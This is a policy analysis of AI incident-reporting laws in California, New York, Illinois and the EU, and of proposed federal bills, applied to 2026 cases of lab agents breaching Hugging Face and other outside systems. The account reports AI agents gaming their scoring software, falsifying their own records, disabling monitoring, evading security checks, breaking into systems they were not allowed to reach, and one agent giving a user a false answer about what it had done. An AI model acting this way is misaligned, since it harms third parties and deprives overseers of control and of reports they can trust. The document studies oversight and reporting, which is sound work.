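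| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
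| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and the state emergency agency | The EU AI Office |
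| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Restricted access to reports on internal use | Confidential reporting channels | The act's confidentiality rules, which allow some sharing with other countries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

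California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers have to report, but only large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, face a fine under the act if they don't.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains the European fine, which can be much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

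A developer's report in California must give only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither list includes what staff had noticed beforehand or who decided to continue. California allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

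All four duties require reporting only to a government office, so OpenAI could have complied with them all without contacting the victim, Hugging Face.

AI companies have no general federal duty to report such incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) points to narrower rules that might apply. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule covers Google's parent company and Meta, but an agent entering three small companies' systems may well be immaterial to businesses as large as these. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, but most of the agents' known break-ins did not expose such data.

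### When the clock starts

None of these deadlines starts when the incident happens. SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its investigators are sure one occurred.

New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to gain time by putting off the determination. According to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. In Illinois the clock starts when the developer learns of the incident, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

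The EU act sets no reporting deadline in days. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission has approved, sets deadlines that depend on severity, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes. A company that signs the code must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must also report if it hasn't confirmed that its model led to the breach but thinks it reasonably likely.

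Suppose that all four laws had been in force and had covered the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI's security team had documented by 12 August. Counting from that date, the New York and Illinois deadlines would have passed on 15 August, the European code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August, all before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. New York's deadline might have passed earlier, because the team presumably had a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred before it finished documenting the case.

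When a reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, as it does in the American crash-reporting order, the law favours a laboratory that never looks for incidents. Article 55 handles this problem better than SB 53 because it requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, which arguably includes searching for them. In California, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, so how hard it has to search depends largely on what it wrote.

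It is also unclear whether the New York and Illinois laws will cover an incident from 2026 that a laboratory finds in 2027. This matters in practice because OpenAI was still reviewing old tests in October.

### What counts in the three states

The state laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. Three of the four categories apply only after harm has happened: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. None of the known break-ins hurt anyone or came near the catastrophic threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

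A developer must also report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these words to the Hugging Face breach soon after OpenAI announced it. They thought each condition was uncertain and the breach arguably did not qualify. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

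The evidence of deception is much stronger now. METR found that the agents set out to fool the scoring software and falsified some of their own records. They also evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The condition about tests is probably met too, because OpenAI designed its version of ExploitGym to measure hacking within a sandbox, not to get the agents to deceive it.

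The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach a long way from any event that could kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. But the condition concerns an increase in risk and does not require a catastrophe to be close. The breach also involved two of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists as ways a model could cause a catastrophe: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The case for reporting is therefore stronger than it looked in July, although a lawyer could still reasonably advise against filing.

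Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased risk until somebody has investigated it. A reporting duty is meant to start that investigation, so it makes little sense for the duty to depend on what the investigation finds.

Two October incidents, in which OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring during routine engineering work, may fit the deception category better than the breach does. Neither happened during a test designed to elicit such behavior, and one agent gave its user a false answer about what it had done. Whether the incidents materially increased catastrophic risk is again debatable. If they did, OpenAI had 15 days to report them to California. OpenAI published its account 14 days after the second incident, but that is not the same as filing a report with the state.

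### Whether Hugging Face was a "serious incident" in Europe

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

On a literal reading, the Hugging Face breach led to none of these harms. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* goes through them in turn. Nobody was hurt, EU law does not treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and nothing public points to a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining category is property, which in this part of the act seems to mean physical objects. California's law expressly includes intangible property, but sets the threshold at a billion dollars.

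The list fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software in a medical device. They added the rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, without changing the definition.

The Commission has tried to close this gap through guidance. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice has a similar provision. The guidelines give the example of "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the wording evidently covers attacks by a model, not only attacks on one. LawAI concludes that it arguably covers the Hugging Face breach, citing the duty's purpose of telling regulators about dangers they could not otherwise see.

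That reading makes better sense of the law, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. A company facing a fine could fairly object that the Commission had added a fifth harm to a list of four. OpenAI and Anthropic are badly placed to make this objection because both have signed the code. OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, so the courts may never have to decide the question in this case. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to file one when the duty to report is unclear.

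### Four events under the definitions

| Event | State definition | EU definition, with the Commission's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | Not reportable: responders are not known to have seen "deceptive techniques" | Arguable: a breach related to the model's "physical infrastructure" |
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable: "serious cybersecurity breach" |
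| Medicare access | Not reportable: no deception "against the frontier developer" | Not reportable: OpenAI never "placed on the market" the model it used |
| False police tip | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" and no deception of Anthropic | Not reportable: no "serious harm" |

The state column applies California's law as it stood in 2026 and would look the same under New York's and Illinois' from January.

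Although the incident behind the 27 June alert had no known victim outside OpenAI, it fits the Commission's phrase about infrastructure more naturally than the Hugging Face breach does, because the agents were moving through OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion was not serious, or that the agents ran on models it had not yet released. If the duty did apply, the code's five-day deadline would have been 2 July, more than a week before the theft of data from Hugging Face began. The AI Office could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything then, because its powers began in August, but it could have asked why the test was still running.

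In the Medicare case, the agent broke into someone else's server and is not known to have deceived OpenAI. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported the case to the AI Office. LawAI suspects that doubt about what the duty covers may explain such gaps.

None of the four laws would have made Anthropic notice the police tip or tell the police about it any sooner. A filter caught the tip, and the small model that sent it may not qualify as a frontier model under the state laws.

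### Models that never reach the market

The EU act excludes research, testing and development of models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was such a model. MLex (2026) points out that the exclusion does not extend to real-world testing, and nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The breach probably does not count as real-world testing, because the act uses that term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan to try its agents on Hugging Face.

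The breach may still fall under the act because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model two days before the first theft of data. LawAI argues that Sol's part was enough, since the reporting duty covers incidents that a model indirectly leads to. OpenAI's report would then have had to cover the prototype too, because omitting the model that carried out most of the breach would leave out the most relevant information.

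This argument depends on a coincidence. If OpenAI had released Sol a week later, or if the prototype had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful, even though the breach would have been the same for Hugging Face. LawAI mentions another incident in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

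The Commission takes a broader view. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has taken much the same position. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the act. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, they argue that the rules do not cover the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected.

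The lawmakers' reading is the plainer one, because the duty in the text depends on whether a company has marketed a model and does not include a test for where an escaped model does damage. A court could still side with the Commission, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by keeping its most dangerous models off the market. Even the Commission's test would not cover the Medicare break-in, because the affected server was in Australia.

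California's law has no such gap for unreleased models. It covers any frontier model, and its report form includes a question about internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state could therefore learn about a troubling prototype before anyone is hurt. But LawAI points out that a company that does little assessment will have little to report. LawAI adds that public data do not confirm whether the prototype used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

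### The EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July disclosures before publishing them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to Hugging Face, which is fast by any of the standards above.

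The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models. The Commission did not name the recipients. In September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, which the Commission was examining. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) connects his statement with the agents' use of a German wiki. Regnier did not say when the report arrived, and his quoted words do not specify which incident it described.

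Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed this at a summit in Dublin, according to Punto Informatico. The AI Office had asked the companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. These are the same subjects as in August, so some of the letters may be the same ones.

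The Commission acted because it found the companies' voluntary information insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays Euronews reporting. The Commission was criticizing the content of the disclosure, and by mid-October it had not found a breach of the act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) described the investigation on 30 November and mentioned no later step.

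"Investigation" somewhat overstates what is publicly known, which is a set of questions. But the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office can then evaluate a model itself and eventually demand changes or restrictions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this sequence as three graduated powers. The office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few.

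The reported subjects do not obviously include what OpenAI's staff saw in May or why the test continued on 27 June. Questions about monitoring could cover both if the AI Office asks whether there were alerts and what happened to them.

### What California has received

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether a laboratory has filed one unless the laboratory announces it. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

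Members of the public may also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review anyone else's. Victims have less access in Europe. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security, and only companies that build on a provider's model can use the channel for complaints about those duties.

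California's first official figures are due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin sending the governor and legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated, which will be difficult if only one or two companies have filed reports. A total of zero could mean either that the laboratories had correctly decided that their break-ins did not qualify or that one of them had failed to report. The governor has already ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that the state doubts whether the current one does.

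## Proposals for mandatory reporting of agent incidents

California officials have said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. Lawmakers, officials and the laboratories have since proposed rules that might cover such breaches, and a House bill from June was already meant to do so. None of these proposals had become law by the beginning of December.

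### Where the proposals stand

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 25 June, two days before the alert at OpenAI. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes him as wanting the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

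Anthropic has privately shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The draft has no legal force, and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as one of several competing proposals. OpenAI has also called for national rules, but as a policy position rather than a bill.

On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced recommendations that state agencies had prepared with four outside experts, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

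The White House used the strongest language. On 4 October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within a week it demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the group considers disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but no means of enforcement or penalty is known. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* calls the demand binding, which is hard to justify without either. The task force then told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer. Clayton said in an interview on 17 October that mandatory reporting was under consideration (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The group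 has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive around 1 February 2027.

### How the designs differ

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations | White House demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Behaviour such as evading oversight or seeking unauthorized access | Loss of control, access to model weights, some deception, catastrophic harm | Major safety incidents | Wider than SB 53, wording undecided | Incidents involving a company's models |
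| Near misses | In, if only luck prevented serious harm | No separate category | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Unreleased models | In, if the Commerce Department designates them | In | Unclear | In, as under SB 53 | In, since test incidents prompted it |
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | 48 hours | Immediately |
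| Recipient | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask | Commerce Department | State agencies | Federal officials |
| Publication | Exempt from public records laws | Anonymous annual totals | Public reports on new models | Unclear | Undecided |
| Independent verification | None, though the department may inspect records | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered evaluators | Licensed verifiers | Outside auditors, under the voluntary accord |
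| State reporting laws | Remain in force | Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker ones | Some overridden | Not applicable | Remain in force |

The most important choice is what should trigger a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates definitions that require actual harm from broader ones that include events that could have caused it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives a good reason to prefer the broader definitions. A developer often sees what its model did but not the damage, because the damage happens on somebody else's systems. The paper proposes requiring early reports when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no one can see both the danger and its results. These conditions fit a model helping with a biological weapon better than most of the 2026 break-ins, which were alarming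 but did limited damage.

Moran's bill goes further and covers incidents that cause no harm. A developer must report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorized access, whether or not it succeeds. The bill exempts behaviour during tests only if a test designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model was not in public use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in public use. OpenAI might have tried to claim this exemption in June because ExploitGym is meant to elicit hacking, but it isn't meant to elicit scans of OpenAI's own network.

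Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's current law requires death or injury. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off.

Moran's near-miss clause covers serious harm that was reasonably likely and was avoided only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's conduct. This fits the case in AISI's test where a GitHub maintainer refused malicious code from an agent, although it is debatable whether the code posed a serious enough risk to public safety.

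Mandatory reporting should cover unreleased models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended a legal duty to report incidents that happen after deployment, but this would not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Moran's bill could also fail to cover such models if the Commerce Department were slow to designate them.

Who receives incident reports affects how freely companies will share information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies that don't regulate. The Pentagon, where Michael works, is also a customer. OpenAI has a military contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). A department that relies on a laboratory's models has a strong reason to learn about their faults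 but may have less reason to disclose them.

Verification helps only if the verifier is free to displease the laboratory. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's experts therefore suggest that the state might assign auditors itself. Federal officials also want independent checks. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, said it would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us" (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). For now, independent checks depend on the voluntary accord. Its signatories promised to hire auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

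A single federal rule would spare companies from filing in several states. But Anthropic's draft might replace California's rules just as the state is tightening them, so Trahan's approach of overriding only weaker laws seems safer.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI begins by noting that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own disclosures, even though reporting laws already existed. Its first recommendation would extend those laws to near misses, and its second would extend them to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second matters more for the alert of 27 June, because it came during an evaluation.

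Thirdly, it proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face breach produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. A compulsory investigation could have examined late May, which was outside the period OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a dedicated agency for such investigations. The Trump administration cut one possible model for that agency, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, in January 2025.

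The fourth recommendation is a more reliable way to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face fought an unknown intruder in July and learned its identity nine days after the first theft. A reliable way to trace the agents to OpenAI could have shortened that delay, though an agent good at breaking into systems may also be good at removing an identifying mark.

GovAI also proposes specifying which data developers must keep and piloting safe harbours, which would legally protect people or companies that report candidly and early. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. GovAI notes that European law has no routine requirement to share lessons. Such a requirement might have helped in July, when Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders and AISI was about to test it with open internet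 access.

These recommendations fit the cases well. "Sufficiently serious" is probably the hardest part to write into law, since the June alert looked minor to the people who handled it. The investigations and the safe harbours are also in tension, because a company will report less freely if its report triggers an inquiry.

### A candid report is also evidence

All these proposals face the problem Hoefer raises, that a frank report helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as engineers. One answer is confidentiality, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. That would protect a company from bad publicity but not necessarily from lawsuits. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue over breaches of the act's reporting rules. The attorneys general of California and Florida are already suing OpenAI on other grounds. A company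 that expects an opponent in court to read its report will write it less frankly. Confidentiality also means that other laboratories don't learn from the incident and victims aren't warned.

US aviation gives limited immunity to pilots who report their own violations. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA found in violation in the previous five years.

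The American scheme is voluntary, but mandatory reporting can offer the same protection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary aviation reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes.

Aviation's protections for people who report incidents are harder to apply to AI for two reasons. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier laboratories, so removing the laboratory's name from a report about 1,200 agents attacking another company would do little to hide its identity. Aviation also mainly protects individuals, while the proposals for AI mostly protect companies. A closer equivalent would protect the on-call responder who reports a bad decision and leave the employer liable for it.

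Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still act on the information to prevent a danger to national security or public safety, and a plaintiff could still prove the underlying facts from other sources.

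A court could therefore still use the messages and alerts from June, because OpenAI did not create them for a report. That limit is sensible, but lawyers would argue over whether later evidence was independent of the report. The bar on using the information to regulate also seems too broad. If reports showed that every laboratory's sandbox had the same hole, an agency might be unable to require the laboratories to fix it until the danger was serious enough. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests the milder option of giving companies regulatory credit for disclosing near misses in good faith.

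The third approach is to punish silence. Moran's bill allows a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues, and the FRONTIER Act up to $1 million. Take the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI's security team had documented by 12 August, and suppose that OpenAI had reported it to the Commerce Department on the day it emailed Australia, 10 September:

| | Report due | Days late | Maximum penalty |
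|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | 19 August | 22 | $44 million |
| FRONTIER Act | 15 August | 26 | $26 million |

These penalties would apply only if the law covered the case. A company's lawyers would take them seriously, but the penalties, like the deadlines in existing laws, would not affect a laboratory that never looks for incidents. Heavy penalties can also lead companies to report on time but disclose as little as possible.

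The approaches work best together. A penalty can get companies to file the basic facts on time, and protection for their later explanations can make them franker. Someone outside each company also has to be able to read the original records, or late and misleading reports will probably go unnoticed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and Brass) similarly treats reporting as a way to give developers and governments better information, which requires that the government receive it.

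### Overload, trade secrets and small firms

Companies can reasonably object that agents misbehave too often to report every case. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors and safeguards. Most are not known to have caused tangible harm. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, stresses getting "actionable information" to the right people.

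If companies filed 30,000 reports a year and each took half an hour to read, reading them would take 15,000 hours, or about eight full-time staff, which a federal department could afford. If 1% of the reports deserved an inquiry like METR's, in which three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, the department would need at least two dozen more people to investigate them.

So a law should sort incidents by type. It should require an individual report within days when an agent reaches a third party's system, tampers with a monitor or attacks its operator's own network. Routine cheating could go into a monthly total, much as American regulators let carmakers report minor crashes. The totals would still show whether a type of behaviour was becoming more common.

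The worry about trade secrets is legitimate but manageable. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that companies may report less if they fear exposing their technology. To protect privacy, the paper also recommends standard categories instead of narrative text, which would probably reveal fewer trade secrets too. But categories alone will rarely show why a responder let a test continue. It would be better to use categories in the public version and require a full narrative for the government. Moran's bill helps because it provides that a company does not lose trade-secret or lawyer-client protection by filing.

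Security is a good reason to delay publishing an unfixed flaw, but not to hide it from the company it endangers. A government database of unfixed flaws would attract hackers, so officials should keep technical details only as long as they need them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes confidential channels for sensitive logs, with partial publication or regular reports on trends.

How much a reporting law would burden small firms depends on whom it covers. Anthropic's June framework, the basis for its draft, would apply only to developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for downstream companies and individuals.

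Two small organizations have shown that organizations of their size can report agent incidents. In October Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that both organizations published accounts without any legal duty to do so, and attributes this to each one's certainty that the other would publish. This pressure works when the victim knows what happened, but in most of the laboratories' cases the victim did not know.

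### Reports from and for more people

A reporting threshold based on computing power or revenue would miss many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should instead depend on how independently an agent acts, where it runs and what tools it has. They cite University of Toronto research showing that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to everyone in the supply chain.

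Anthropic's false police tip supports requiring reports from every business that uses an agent, since a small model sent the tip. But the laboratories' incidents involved thousands of agents with their safeguards off, and covering every business would produce many more reports. Starting with the laboratories and adding high-risk uses later is probably more workable.

Riley (2026) reports that the Washington State attorney general's office has recommended a law requiring businesses and organizations that use AI to tell residents if an agent gains unauthorized access to their personal information. This would close a gap in the federal bills, which focus on reports to the government rather than to the people affected. The law would not have covered the Medicare portal incident, in which OpenAI found no sign that its agent accessed patient records, and it would do little for a company whose code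 or passwords an agent has taken.

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face wants incident details to reach the widest audience. He believes AI safety "will be solved in the open", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The details he asked OpenAI to release in July would presumably have to include the agents' traces, which are step-by-step records of their reasoning and actions. Outsiders could check a company's account against the traces, which they could not do with only a summary. Traces may also contain stolen passwords and working attacks, so someone would have to edit them first, and the company whose conduct is in question should not do this alone.

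### What an outsider would have learned in May and June

If these designs had been law in 2026, OpenAI's two early signals might have produced the following deadlines:

| | Message board and internet access, about 26 May | Alert of 27 June | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | 2 June | 4 July | Whether the Commerce Department had designated the model |
| FRONTIER Act | 29 May | 30 June | Whether this was "loss of control" |
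| California's recommendations | 28 May | 29 June | How the state would define an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Unclear | Whether either was a "major" incident |
| White House demand | At once | At once | What counts as an incident, and what happens to a company that ignores the demand |

Moran's bill has the longest deadline, seven days, but is the most likely to cover both signals, since it explicitly mentions bypassing safeguards and seeking unauthorized access. That would still have been soon enough, because the agents did not begin taking Hugging Face's data until 11 July.

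Even if the company had been required to report, someone there would still have had to recognize the signal and pass it on. In early July OpenAI's incident leaders did not know that the message board existed, so the people preparing a report might not have known either. An independent verifier with access to staff and records could have found out, but the FRONTIER Act would only require verifiers to report once every six months. The act would also let the public submit confidential reports. If that includes employees, a member of the late-May team could have written to the Commerce Department without waiting for a manager.

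The department would then have had to understand the report and ask why the work was continuing. Neither House bill would have required the department to alert Hugging Face, and the bills' reporting duties would not have required OpenAI to do so either. OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May. If Hugging Face had learned of this by early June, it would have had about five weeks to cancel the exposed tokens and watch for more such traffic.
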